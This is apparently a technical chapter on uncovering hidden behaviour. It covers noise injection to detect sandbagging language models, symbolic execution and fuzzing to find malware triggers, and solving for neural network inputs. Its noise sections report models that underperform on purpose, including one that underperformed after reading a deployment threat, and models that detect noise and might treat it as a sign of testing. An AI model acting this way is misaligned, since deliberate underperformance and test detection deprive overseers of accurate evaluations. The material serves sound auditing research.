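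The nearest equivalent in software is flipping random bits in the program. On most PCs, the instructions "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by one bit. Flipping that bit in the program with the hidden branch makes it take the branch for every x except 333,333,331. If the program is 60 bytes long, a random flip hits this bit once in 480 tries on average, while a random x opens the branch once in 4.3 billion. The analyst would see what the branch does but still not know which x opens it. In a 100-megabyte program, a random flip is very unlikely to hit the right bit, and many flips would crash the program. The method is much more practical in a network, which usually tolerates small changes to all its weights at once.

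### Why noise might undo concealment

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) assumes that noise should almost never substantially improve a model that is already doing its best. It also assumes that noise will sometimes raise a sandbagging model's score by disrupting the concealment while leaving the ability partly intact.

This method depends on concealment being only slightly stronger than the ability it hides. In a made-up example, a model answers correctly when the right answer's score is ahead of the others. Its knowledge adds 3 to that lead and its concealment subtracts 4, so the lead is −1 and the model answers wrongly. Noise that shifts the lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 restores the right answer about 16% of the time. In a model with the same knowledge and no concealment, the lead is 3, and the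 same noise produces a wrong answer only about 0.1% of the time. If the concealment subtracted 10 instead, noise large enough to overcome it would probably destroy the knowledge too.

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose what to disturb. Noise in the weights usually affects every layer. Noise in the activations can be limited to one layer, which the analyst then has to choose.
2. Choose a range of noise sizes, from zero up to the point where the text stops making sense. The size is the standard deviation of the random numbers.
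3. Draw several sets of random numbers, called noise vectors, because any one of them may do nothing useful.
4. Give the same test questions to each noised copy and to the undisturbed model.
5. Divide the best noised score by the undisturbed score to get the improvement ratio.

### Noise in the weights

Tice and colleagues swept the noise size from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, using five noise vectors. They first tested models instructed to answer badly. The questions covered school science, general knowledge, hazardous knowledge and school maths (the GSM8K problem set). The improvement ratio was between 1.18 and 10.29 for these models, and between 1.00 and 1.14 for the same models when asked to do their best. A single sweep through the noise sizes beat the normal model's best gain 61% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 100% of the time for a password-locked version of Mistral 7B.

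The experiments covered two password-locked models. Without the password, noise gave ratios of 5.0 for a DeepSeek maths model and 3.12 for the Mistral model. With the password, the ratios were 1.00 and 1.01, so noise made almost no difference when the models were already showing their ability.

The ratio can exaggerate improvement when the starting score is low. Going from 5% to 25% gives a ratio of 5, while going from 60% to 90% gives only 1.5. On multiple-choice tests, the ratio can also rise without the model recovering any knowledge. A model that deliberately avoids the right answer might score 10% on questions with four options. If noise merely made it guess at random, it would score 25%, a ratio of 2.5. An analyst should report the scores as well as the ratio, and check that the noised score is well above chance.

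The most realistic test used Mistral Large, a much bigger model. Its instructions asked for its best performance, but it also had to read a file warning that scoring above 5% on arithmetic would stop its deployment and lead to the removal of its arithmetic knowledge. The model scored 66.6% on 30 GSM8K problems. Two noised copies scored 100%, and their written reasoning did not mention the warning. The test was small, and the underperformance was fragile. The model returned to full performance without noise when the researchers deleted a phrase in the instructions about the answers being monitored.

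### Noise in the activations

Informal experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, added noise at layer 7 of 28. In one, the prompt contained solved examples with a square marking the correct option, followed by a new question with the square marking a wrong option. Qwen usually chose the marked option, and when it was asked why, its explanation usually didn't mention the square. With noise, its explanations mentioned the square more often. They never did when the examples had no squares, so the noise was not simply making the model talk about squares.

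Noise also made Qwen more truthful when a user wrote "I am 4. How does Santa create gifts?", although truthfulness was measured only by whether the answer contained the word "fiction". When the prompt told Qwen to answer sums like a toddler who always makes mistakes, noise clearly helped if the model had to answer at once, but only moderately if it could reason step by step.

A password-locked DeepSeek model was harder to unlock with noise. At temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token, noise gave no gain on 32 maths problems. At temperature 1, where the choice is partly random, the best of 100 noise vectors gave a small gain. Using noise to find good answers for further training did not reliably help. Tice and colleagues had raised a similar locked model's score fivefold, but they added noise to the weights and used easier problems, and it is unclear which difference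 mattered.

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a layer's activations to push the model towards some behaviour. In the Qwen experiments, trained vectors brought out the hidden behaviour more efficiently than random ones. One training method, MELBO, fixes the vector's length and searches for the direction that changes the later layers' activations most. Unlike fine-tuning, it needs no correct answers. In an informal report, a newer version of the method found a vector that raised a password-locked DeepSeek model's score from 3% to 23% on MATH, a set of competition problems. This gain was much larger than the one from random activation noise, though the score was still low.

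### A tougher pair of locked models

Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute added random noise to the weights of two password-locked models, Cedar and Oak, both made from Llama 3.3 70B. They did this after a blind audit had ended, so they knew which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. This made the test easier than a real investigation.

The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were not. The difference is probably real (p = 0.018), but the spreads around the two averages, 0.116 and 0.076, are larger than the gap between them, so no cut-off would separate the two groups well. For models that were only instructed to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2. Concealment that comes from a prompt therefore seems easier to disrupt than concealment trained into the weights to resist detection.

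Taylor and colleagues also compared each ratio with how far the model had fallen below the original Llama on that task. The correlation was 0.74, and the pattern was the same with and without the password. Adding noise therefore shows that a model is scoring below its ability, but not whether it is doing so deliberately. Oak, for example, scored higher with noise on reasoning and science questions where nobody had meant it to underperform.

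### Gains in honest models

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) seems to weaken the assumption that noise almost never improves an honest model. Gan and Isola added random noise of size 0.005 to the weights of ordinary language models and found that it often improved performance on a particular task. A larger share of noise vectors helped in larger models, but a vector that helped with one task tended to hurt others. They also drew up to 5,000 noised copies, kept the 50 that did best on some sample questions, and took a majority vote of their answers. On Countdown, a number puzzle, this raised Llama 3.1 8B from 10.8% to 63.6%, which is 5.9 times the original score. Only one of the sandbagging models in the earlier work had a higher ratio, although those ratios came from five noise vectors and no voting.

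Gan and Isola say that some of the gain comes from better formatting. A model that works out the right answer but writes it in the wrong format gets no credit, and noise that corrects the format raises its score. An auditor could mistake the higher score for evidence of sandbagging.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but found that they don't depend on changing the weights. They instead added a fixed random bonus or penalty to the final score of each token in the vocabulary. With the same selection and voting, this raised a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model from 63.3% to 81.3% on competition maths, compared with 74.7% for noise in the weights. They attribute the gains to trying varied answers, keeping the variants that do well, and voting. On a chemistry task, part of the improvement came from predicting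 the most common answer more often.

These later results suggest that an auditor needs a normal model for comparison, although Tice and colleagues thought that gains from noise were distinctive enough without one. An auditor should apply the same procedure to models of similar size that nobody suspects, choose the best noise vectors on one set of questions, and measure the gain on another. As a control, the auditor could also add random bonuses to the output scores. If these help as much as noise in the weights does, the gain is poor evidence that the noise broke a concealment mechanism inside the model.

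### Choosing the size of the noise

Very small changes to weights add up. If a neuron adds 4,000 products and its input activations are all about 1, random changes of size 0.01 to its weights shift the sum by about 0.63 (0.01 times the square root of 4,000). This happens in every neuron of every layer. Tice and colleagues stopped at 0.01 because the models became incoherent above it. Within that range, the best size varied from 0.0004 for Mistral 7B to 0.0052 for the locked DeepSeek model, so an analyst has to test a range of sizes for each model.

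The sizes also depend on how the noise is added, so a published size is of little use to a reader who doesn't know the method. To save time, Tice and colleagues sometimes added noise through adapters, which are pairs of small matrices whose product is added to a layer's weights. By their conversion formula, noise of 0.005 added directly to the weights corresponds to about 0.119 in the adapters they used.

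The effect of noise in activations varies even more. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, showed eight open models two sentences, added noise to the activations for one sentence, and asked which sentence had the noise. They also asked easy questions about the sentences, such as which was about animals, to find the noise level that began to damage comprehension. The table gives their results for five of the models.

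| Model | Largest noise the model could not locate | Largest noise with at least 95% of easy answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 0.14 | 0.27 |

Noise of 0.05 would badly damage Mistral Small, while Qwen3 could not even locate noise of that size. These figures come from adding noise at every layer, so an analyst who disturbs a single layer needs different ones. The analyst can use the easy questions to find the upper limit for any set-up with little effort.

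In the same experiments, most of the models could apparently detect the noise, which is a problem for the method. When asked whether anything had disturbed a single sentence, they answered yes at least 95.9% of the time at the top of their noise range, compared with at most 12.6% without noise. Recording activations, by contrast, leaves nothing for a model to detect. A model hiding an ability could treat noise as a sign of a test, much as some malware treats a debugger. Fornasiere and colleagues did not test whether any model does this.

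### When noise finds nothing

Noise that is too large is easy to recognise, because the text becomes incoherent and scores fall for every noise vector. A sweep in which nothing improves is harder to interpret. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) argues that random noise finds a behaviour only if a wide range of weights around the original produces it. If the range is narrow, random noise misses the behaviour, even though a small change to the weights may be enough to produce it. A sweep without improvement could therefore mean either that the model has no hidden ability or that the ability needs a more precise change than random noise is likely to make.

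Noise is less likely to reveal a hidden ability on long tasks, because it can also cause mistakes along the way. If noise unlocks an ability but has a 5% chance of spoiling each step, a model finishes a 20-step task without a mistake about 36% of the time, and a 200-step task about once in 28,000 tries. Results on longer tasks are mixed. The school maths problems that Tice and colleagues used take several steps, and noise still helped. Taylor and colleagues say the signal was noisier but detectable on tasks where the model takes a series of actions, and cite Oak's gain at tic-tac-toe. But elsewhere they say Oak sandbagged only on a set of hacking exercises, so the gain may not reflect concealment. Repeating the test across many noise sizes and vectors also takes a lot of computation when each task is long.

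Even a successful noise vector is useful only if someone can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. In maths, one correct solution in 10,000 tries would be valuable because a program can check them all. But if a noised model says that it has been deceiving its users, a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the noise has revealed something true or made the model say something strange.

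## Solving for a program's inputs with symbolic execution

A fuzzer tries inputs until one reaches a hidden branch, whereas symbolic execution calculates an input that reaches it. An engine runs the program with a symbol in place of each input value and collects the conditions under which the program takes each path. A constraint solver then finds input values that satisfy a path's conditions or shows that none exist.

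King (1976), in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, presented the method as a compromise between testing and proof. Testing covers only the inputs tried. A proof covers every input but requires an exact specification of what the program should do. One symbolic run covers a whole class of inputs, often an infinite one, and needs no specification.

### What the engine keeps track of

*A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) describes the engine's state as three items: the next statement to execute, a store that holds each variable's value as a formula over the input symbols, and the path condition, which is the set of constraints an input must satisfy to follow the path so far. The path condition starts as "true" because every input reaches the first statement. An assignment changes the store. At a branch that could go either way, the engine forks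 by copying the state, then adds the branch's condition to one copy's path condition and the opposite condition to the other's.

The program with the hidden branch has one input, here written α, and one branch.

| Next statement | Stored values | Path condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read x | None | True |
| Compute y = 3x + 7 | x = α | True |
| Compare y with 1,000,000,000 | x = α, y = 3α + 7 | True |
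| Start of the hidden branch | x = α, y = 3α + 7 | 3α + 7 = 1,000,000,000 |
| Print "OK" | x = α, y = 3α + 7 | 3α + 7 ≠ 1,000,000,000 |

The engine sends the last two conditions to the solver. For the hidden branch, the solver immediately returns 333,333,331. For the other, it may return any other number, such as 0. The analyst then runs the original program on 333,333,331 to check whether it takes the hidden branch. This confirms the answer even if the engine has bugs.

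The engine doesn't fork at every branch. If the path condition already includes α > 10 and the program tests whether α > 5, only the true side is possible, so the engine continues without forking. If the solver shows that no value satisfies a path condition, the engine drops the path.

The solver has to use the same arithmetic as the processor. King's idealised version used whole numbers of any size and ignored overflow. Suppose the program compared 3x + 7 with 1,000,000,001 instead. No whole number x satisfies that equation, so a solver using ordinary arithmetic would report that no input can open the branch. In 32-bit arithmetic, x = 3,196,644,862 opens it, because 3x + 7 is 9,589,934,593, which wraps around twice to 1,000,000,001. Cadar and Sen (2013), in *Symbolic Execution For Software Testing*, say that treating machine integers as ordinary ones may be more efficient, but can make an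 engine miss paths or explore impossible ones.

### A check that the solver cannot undo

Now suppose the program computes a cryptographic hash of x, such as SHA-256, and takes the hidden branch only if the result equals a stored 256-bit value. The engine can still write down the path condition, since SHA-256 consists of additions, shifts and bitwise operations. But SHA-256 applies them over 64 rounds, after which every bit of the result depends on every bit of x.

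A solver can find α in 3α + 7 = 1,000,000,000 by undoing the addition and then the multiplication. Nobody knows a practical way to undo SHA-256, whose designers chose its operations to prevent this. A solver can fix some of the bits of α and work out what follows, but it can deduce almost nothing until it has fixed nearly all of them. It is in effect guessing, and each guess takes longer than running the program.

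For a 32-bit x, hashing every possible value is a better option than using the solver. Neither approach is feasible for a random 16-byte password.

The analyst may not need the password, though. Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues (2007), in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, consider malware that attacks only if the SHA-1 hash of its input matches a stored value. When the solver runs out of time, an engine could assume the condition holds and continue, which would show what the attack code does but not whether any input reaches it. Flipping the jump by hand has the same drawback. Neither method reveals the hidden code if the programmer has encrypted it with a key made from the password.

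### How the paths multiply

A program that tests 30 independent properties of its input, one after another, has 2^30 paths, or about 1.07 billion. At a millisecond per path, an engine needs about 12 days to follow them all, or about 35 years if there are 40 tests. Bailey and Nicholas (2025), in *Symbolic Execution in Practice*, describe as an example a function that checks whether the first byte is "A", then whether the second is "B", and so on. They say the pattern is common in device drivers and programs that read files.

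Yet two inputs, one that passes every check and one that fails every check, are enough to take every branch of that function both ways. The other billion paths are only new combinations of the same code. Some bugs need a particular combination, but an analyst who mainly wants to run every line can skip nearly all of those paths.

The number of paths depends on how the branches are arranged as well as how many there are. If each check runs only when the previous one has succeeded, as in a password comparison that stops at the first wrong character, 30 checks give 31 paths.

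Loops can be worse, because the number of iterations may depend on the input. King's example raises X to the power Y by multiplying Y times. The engine finds one path for Y below 1, another for Y = 1, another for Y = 2, and so on, so it never finishes. If each of N iterations also contains an independent branch, that loop alone has 2^N paths.

Real programs usually cause fewer forks than the worst case. Cadar and Sen report that, in experiments on medium-sized applications, fewer than 42% of the executed statements depended on the symbolic input, and often fewer than 20% of the input-dependent branches could go both ways. Earlier branches can also determine later ones. If a program runs two loops of N iterations each, a path that leaves the first loop after three iterations has N = 3 in its path condition, so the second loop causes no forks.

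The number of unfinished states is still large. In *KLEE* (2008), Cadar, Dunbar and Engler tested an engine of that name on Coreutils, a set of 89 everyday Unix commands such as `ls` and `sort`. With a 1-gigabyte memory limit, the number of unfinished states peaked at 51,385 for the average command and 95,982 for `hostid`.

### Exploring fewer paths

An engine that cannot explore every path has to choose which state to continue. Choosing at random from the list of states works badly, because a loop that forks on every round soon fills the list. Suppose one side of the first fork leads into such a loop and has produced 1,023 states, while the other side has produced one. A random choice picks that one state once in 1,024 tries on average. KLEE walks down the tree of forks from the start of the program and picks a side at random at each fork, so it picks that state half the time. It alternates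 this rule with one that favours states likely to reach new code soon. Such rules find bugs sooner, but they leave some paths unexplored and give no assurance about them.

Limiting the number of loop iterations or the size of the input makes the search finite. In most of the Coreutils runs, KLEE gave each command a few short arguments, eight bytes of standard input and one eight-byte file. A bug that needs a nine-byte file cannot appear in such a run. For eight commands with poor results, the researchers read the manual and allowed larger inputs, which they found easy.

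Merging reduces the number of states without skipping any paths. Suppose a loop replaces each of 20 numbers with its absolute value. Each number may or may not be negative, so there are 2^20 paths, or about a million. The engine can instead keep one state in which each result is "α if α is at least 0, otherwise −α". Cadar and Sen warn that this moves the complexity to the solver, which must now handle all those alternatives in one formula. Merging helps a lot if a later check concerns only one of the numbers, because the solver then has just two cases to consider. If the check concerns the sum of all 20, merging may save nothing. Stephens, Grosen and colleagues (2016) say in *Driller* that even Veritesting, an advanced merging method, only delays the explosion in paths.

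An engine can also run one component symbolically without the rest of the program, giving it unconstrained values for everything the rest would normally supply. Stephens and colleagues point out that the solver then returns an input for the component but not one that makes the program reach it. For example, if a function divides by a count, an engine that runs only this function will report a crash when the count is 0, even if every caller checks for 0 first. Lazy test generation, as Cadar and Sen call it, explores a function in this way and then tries to extend each path it finds into a run of the whole program.

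### Memory addresses, system calls and slow solvers

Many programs read element i of an array, where i depends on the input, so the engine can't determine which value the program read. King saw two options and found neither very satisfactory. The engine can fork once for each possible element, so one lookup by an input byte may create 256 states and two may create 65,536. Or it can store a conditional value ("if i = 1 then x, else if i = 3 then y"), which makes the formulas longer.

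KLEE represents each block of memory separately, and when an address could fall in several blocks, it forks once for each. Its developers say their solver could almost never have handled formulas that treat all of memory as a single array. Most programs they tested used input-dependent addresses that could fall in only one block, so KLEE rarely had to fork for this reason. Binaries are harder because they do not show where one block ends and the next begins. Brumley and colleagues' engine has to treat a write to an unknown address as possibly affecting every later read, though they rarely met such addresses in their tests.

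System calls are a problem because the operating system's code is not part of the program. KLEE replaces about 40 calls with simplified models written in about 2,500 lines of C. If the file name passed to an `open` call depends on the input and the user has allowed N symbolic files, KLEE forks N + 1 times, once for each file and once for failure. It can also simulate failed calls, such as those caused by a full disk. Simulating these failures raised total coverage of Coreutils from 79.9% to 84.5%, and coverage of the command `pwd` from 21.2% to 72.6%.

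A symbolic execution engine explores only the behavior that its models of the environment allow. When a program opens a file by a fixed name, KLEE tries to open the real file. The program described earlier that looks for ".hidden_authorization_file" would therefore always fail to open it, and KLEE would never explore the code that runs when the file exists.

Solving constraints usually takes most of the running time. In one experiment, researchers ran KLEE on many of the Coreutils commands for five minutes each, then repeated the same work with two shortcuts, separately and together. The first shortcut removes constraints that share no variables with the query. If the path condition is i < j, j < 20 and k > 0, the engine can drop k > 0 when it checks whether i could be 20. The second reuses old answers. If i = 5 and j = 8 satisfied an earlier set of constraints, the engine tries those values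 on a similar set before calling the solver. The first shortcut alone cut the average time from 300 seconds to 166, and the second alone cut it to 177. Together they cut it to 20 seconds and the average number of solver calls from 13,717 to 699, because removing irrelevant constraints lets more queries reuse an old answer.

Shortcuts don't help much when the constraint itself is hard to solve, as is often the case when it multiplies unknowns together. Bailey and Nicholas also list floating-point arithmetic as an open problem, and neural networks compute almost entirely in floating point.

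### Mixing real values with symbols

Many engines handle difficult constraints by running the program on real input alongside the symbolic execution, a method called concolic execution, from "concrete" and "symbolic". The engine might start the small program at x = 5. The program prints "OK", and the engine records that the run satisfied 3α + 7 ≠ 1,000,000,000. It then negates that condition, solves for α, and runs the program again with the result. The real run decides each branch, so the engine needs the solver only to find a new path.

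The real values can also stand in for anything the solver cannot handle. In an example from Cadar and Sen, a program checks whether x equals the remainder of y² divided by 50 and, if so, whether x is greater than y + 10. If both conditions hold, it reaches an error. The first run uses x = 22 and y = 7 and fails the first check. If the solver cannot reason about y², the engine replaces y with its actual value, and the condition becomes x = 49. The next run uses x = 49 and y = 7 and reaches the error.

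Fixing y at 7 makes the engine miss some paths. To pass the first check, x then has to be 49. Because 49 is greater than 17, the engine never generates an input that passes the first check and fails the second, although x = 1, y = 1 is such an input. Cadar and Sen think losing a few paths is clearly better than stopping.

The engine can also predict the wrong path. Baldoni and colleagues describe a program that calls an outside function to replace x with its absolute value, then tests whether x is negative. An engine that cannot follow the outside function treats x as unchanged and solves for a negative input to reach the other branch. The program makes that input positive and takes the same branch as before.

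### What symbolic execution has found

King's group at IBM started building an engine called EFFIGY in 1973. It handled a small language with only whole numbers, and when a branch could go either way, a user could choose which side to follow. King used it to check a binary search, which looks for a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. For a list of five unknown elements, the engine found eleven outcomes, because the value can equal any of the five elements or fall into any of the six gaps around them. Eleven symbolic runs covered every possible list of that length, but King called the result only "some evidence" that the program would always find an element. Practical use of EFFIGY was still very limited, partly because proving conditions automatically was hard.

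By 2008 solvers had improved enough for KLEE to work on unmodified programs in everyday use. It ran for about an hour on each of the 89 Coreutils commands. The tests it generated covered 84.5% of the commands' own code, compared with 67.7% for tests the developers had written over 15 years. The researchers also ran 15 of the commands on random inputs for 65 minutes each, and these covered less code than the developers' tests did. KLEE generated only 3,321 tests, about 37 per command, and found ten bugs, three of which dated from 1992 or earlier.

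One of the three was in `pr`, which lays out text for printing. The program expands each tab into spaces in a buffer as long as the tab is wide, for example 8 characters. It calculates how many spaces to write as 8 minus the remainder of the current position divided by 8. For positive positions the result is at most 8. But backspaces can make the position negative, and in C the remainder of −7 divided by 8 is −7, so at position −7 the program writes 15 characters into a buffer of 8.

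A fuzzer could run that line millions of times without using a backspace. Engines like KLEE are better suited to such bugs because they don't depend on which values happen to come up. Before each division or memory access, KLEE asks the solver whether any input that follows the current path would cause an error. It would easily find the bug in the earlier example of dividing a total by a count.

The results need two qualifications. The commands are small, mostly between 2,000 and 6,000 executable lines including library code. KLEE looks for crashes and failed internal checks, while the developers' tests mostly check that the output is right. The researchers partly addressed the second by having KLEE compare 67 commands with their counterparts in BusyBox, another set of Unix tools. If two programs that should do the same thing gave different output, at least one was suspect. The comparison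 found incorrect output as well as many harmless inconsistencies.

Microsoft used the method on much larger programs with its tool SAGE, which runs a program on an existing file and reverses the recorded conditions one at a time to make new files. Baldoni and colleagues report that SAGE had been running around the clock since 2008 and revealed nearly 30% of all the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7. Other analysis tools and ordinary fuzzing had missed these bugs. The 30% figure comes from SAGE's developers. SAGE's results depend heavily on the starting file, because SAGE explores only some of a program's paths.

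### Finding what sets malware off

For a reverse engineer, the most useful result of symbolic execution may be the condition that triggers a behaviour. Brumley and colleagues built MineSweeper to find such conditions for hidden behaviour in malware. Their example is a worm that attacks a website only at 10:06 on 9 November. A sandbox run started at a random minute of the year would have a 1 in 525,600 chance of triggering the attack.

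The analyst first specifies which kinds of input might be triggers, such as the clock, the keyboard or the network. If the analyst doesn't know, MineSweeper can monitor a run and list the inputs the program uses. It then treats these inputs as symbols and everything else as ordinary values. The worm checks the day, hour, month and minute, and the solver finds that all four checks pass at 10:06 on 9 November. MineSweeper runs the worm again and supplies that time whenever the worm reads the clock, so the analyst can watch the attack.

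MineSweeper works on binaries without source code, and it can handle packed programs because it runs them in an emulator. Brumley and colleagues tested it on several real malware samples. The whole analysis usually took less than 30 minutes, and they estimate that a person might have needed days. These few successes don't show how often the method works on malware in general, and no tool can find every trigger in every program. MineSweeper also explores one iteration of each loop before it tries more, so it would be slow to find a trigger that requires hundreds of iterations.

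The sandbox that Moser and colleagues built also changed inputs to force untaken branches. Both tools can fail if the malware stores a hash of the command that triggers it instead of the command itself, because the solver then has to invert the hash, which is the problem it handles worst.

### Taking turns with a fuzzer

Fuzzers and symbolic engines tend to get stuck in different places. Ognawala, Petrovska and Beckers (2017) say in *An Exploratory Survey of Hybrid Testing Techniques Involving Symbolic Execution and Fuzzing* that fuzzing can follow some paths to their full depth in a reasonable time, while symbolic execution covers most of the branches near the start of a program. Combining the two therefore seems natural, but only 9 of the 77 papers they reviewed proposed doing so.

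Driller was among the nine. Stephens and colleagues describe a program as a set of compartments separated by checks for particular values. Within a compartment, almost any input works, and a fuzzer explores it quickly. To reach the next compartment, the input has to contain a specific value, such as the name of a command.

1. The fuzzer, AFL, runs until it stops finding new paths.
2. The symbolic engine follows the inputs that the fuzzer has saved. At each branch it looks for a side that no saved input has taken.
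3. The solver calculates inputs that take those sides.
4. The fuzzer starts again from the new inputs.

In Stephens and colleagues' talk on Driller, one toy program accepts any number between 10 and 100, which a few random guesses are enough to find. Another accepts only a number above 10 whose square is 152,399,025. Random guessing is very unlikely to find it, but the solver finds 12,345. A larger example in the paper reads a configuration file that must begin with a particular number and contain certain keywords. The fuzzer alone never guesses the number, and the symbolic execution engine alone gets stuck in the many branches of the code that reads the file. Driller reaches the bug by alternating between the two.

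Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 programs from the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a competition that DARPA announced in 2013 for systems that find, exploit and repair flaws without human help. Driller found more flaws than fuzzing alone or symbolic execution alone. It found as many as the round's top-scoring team did in the same time.

DARPA had supplied these programs for the competition, so they may not be typical of other software. Michal Zalewski, who wrote AFL, said in a mailing-list discussion (Eißfeldt, 2016, *'Driller' tool uses AFL*) that DARPA's programs would not have been his first choice, and neither would running them in an emulator, which is slow. But he thought that the benchmark was probably fair and that several other experiments had supported the general approach.

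Fuzzers have also improved since. AFL++ could probably pass both kinds of check in the configuration example without a solver, using split comparisons and a dictionary. A solver helps more with checks that combine many parts of the input. Suppose the last two bytes of a file must equal the sum of all the others. Almost every mutation makes the sum wrong, but a solver can change the file and correct the last two bytes together.

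### Language models in the solver's place

Language-model agents can now do some of the solver's work by reading code. The agents that Shafique and colleagues studied worked out which inputs would reach suspicious operations in this way. A solver would need a formula for every instruction on the way to the operation, but an agent can make a good guess at the input and immediately check it by running the program.

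This makes agents useful where solvers struggle, for example when a program expects a long, well-formed document or calls library functions that nobody has modeled. Agents have no advantage on cryptographic hashes. They also cannot replace a solver for showing that no input follows a path, which the solver does by proving that the path condition has no solution, provided the engine built the condition correctly. An agent's failure to find an input doesn't prove this, because another agent may still find one.

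A sensible approach would be to have a language model pick the branches worth pursuing and draft models of system calls, much as Google's model drafts fuzz targets, and leave exact arithmetic to the solver. It is hard to tell from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge how much this would help, because its ranking compares whole systems and doesn't measure what a solver contributed to each.

### Choosing between a fuzzer and a solver

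Ognawala and colleagues suggest fuzzing for a short time and then using symbolic execution on the branches that the fuzzer has not taken. When to switch depends roughly on how long the fuzzer would need to pass a check. If a random change has a chance p of passing and the fuzzer makes r tries a second, it needs about 1/(p × r) seconds on average. At 10,000 tries a second, a check on two exact bytes takes about 7 seconds, so a solver is not worth setting up. A check on four exact bytes takes about five days, while a solver may need less than a second. If the program takes a second to run, even the two-byte check takes 18 hours.

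| Situation | What to try first |
|---|---|
| The program runs quickly and accepts most inputs | Fuzzer |
| The fuzzer is stuck at a comparison with a fixed value or word | Fuzzer with split comparisons or a dictionary |
| The fuzzer is stuck at a check that combines several parts of the input | Solver, starting from the fuzzer's saved inputs |
| The program runs slowly, or does something only on a certain date or command | Solver, with only those inputs as symbols |
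| The analyst has to show that no input reaches a piece of code | Solver, on a small component whose loops have a fixed length |
| The check compares a cryptographic hash | Every possible input if there are few enough, otherwise a forced jump |

The fifth row is the only one in which nothing can replace the solver, and it is also the most demanding. The engine has to finish every path, so it can't use search rules, tight loop limits or fixed real values, which all leave something out. It can still merge paths, as long as the solver can handle the longer formulas.

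## Solving for a network's inputs

A constraint solver can work on a program because each branch gives it a condition to solve. Many neural networks have branches too. Their most common unit, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This is equivalent to an "if" statement, so a network with 300 ReLUs is a program with 300 branches. The activation pattern lists which units are on and which are off for a given input, and it corresponds to the path an input takes through a program.

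Along each path, the same units are always on, so the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, and its output is a linear function of the input. The path condition is also linear, because it requires only that each unit's sum be above 0 if the unit is on and at most 0 if it is off.

### Two units by hand

Suppose a network has one input x, between 0 and 10, and two units. Unit A computes x − 2 and unit B computes x − 6, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. The network's output is A − 2B. The network does something unwanted when its output reaches 3.5, and an analyst wants to find an x that causes this.

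| A | B | Condition on x | Output | Output of 3.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | x ≤ 2 | 0 | Never |
| On | Off | 2 < x ≤ 6 | x − 2 | x from 5.5 to 6 |
| On | On | x > 6 | 10 − x | x above 6, up to 6.5 |
| Off | On | x ≤ 2 and x > 6 | None | Impossible pattern |

Any x from 5.5 to 6.5 will do. If the threshold were 5 instead, the second row would need x ≥ 7, which contradicts x ≤ 6, and the third would need x ≤ 5, which contradicts x > 6. This proves that no input in the range reaches 5, which no number of test runs could do.

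Two units have four combinations of on and off, and 300 units have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Many of these cannot occur, such as the one in the last row of the table. If all 300 units were in one layer and the network had a single input, each unit would switch at one input value, so there could be at most 301 patterns. With five inputs, the limit for one layer is about 20 billion. Units in later layers can switch at many places, so deeper networks can have far more patterns, and there are too many to list, as with the paths of a large program.

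### Solvers built for networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapts the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints. Simplex starts from values that may violate some constraints and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex does the same with the rule that a unit outputs its sum or 0, whichever is larger. It splits on a unit, trying it as on and then as off, only after repairing that unit five times.

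It also tracks the range each value can take, which often makes splitting unnecessary. One split on B is enough to show that the little network's output never reaches 5. If B is off, x is at most 6, so A is at most 4 and so is the output. If B is on, x is above 6, so A must be on, and the output is 10 − x, which is below 4. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled all the others.

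The solver Reluplex was tested on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype's 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, were a proposed replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right". On eight simple questions about two of these networks, the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three within the four-hour limit. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

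Reluplex proved for 42 networks that they never report "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with another aircraft directly ahead. Harder questions took much longer. A property about distant, slower aircraft took about four and a half days in total for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input that made one network give an instruction it was not supposed to give. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which is faster than exact arithmetic but can introduce rounding errors, so they describe a true guarantee as a future goal.

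*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepCheck, a tool that translates an image classifier into an ordinary program and analyses it symbolically. The full program is too complex to analyse, so DeepCheck examines much less of it. According to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), it searches for changes to one or two pixels that alter the classification while keeping the original image's activation pattern.

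This resembles concolic execution, where a real run chooses the path. In the little network, an analyst could run x = 3, see that A is on and B is off, and solve x − 2 = 3.5 to get x = 5.5. This search would miss x = 6.4, which also gives 3.5, because B is on there. Searching only one activation pattern can find a bad input quickly, but it cannot show that none exists.

### Bounding the output

Most current tools avoid listing patterns by passing a whole range of inputs through the network at once. For x from 0 to 10, A lies between 0 and 8 and B between 0 and 4, so A − 2B lies between −8 and 8. These bounds are correct but too loose to rule out an output of 5.

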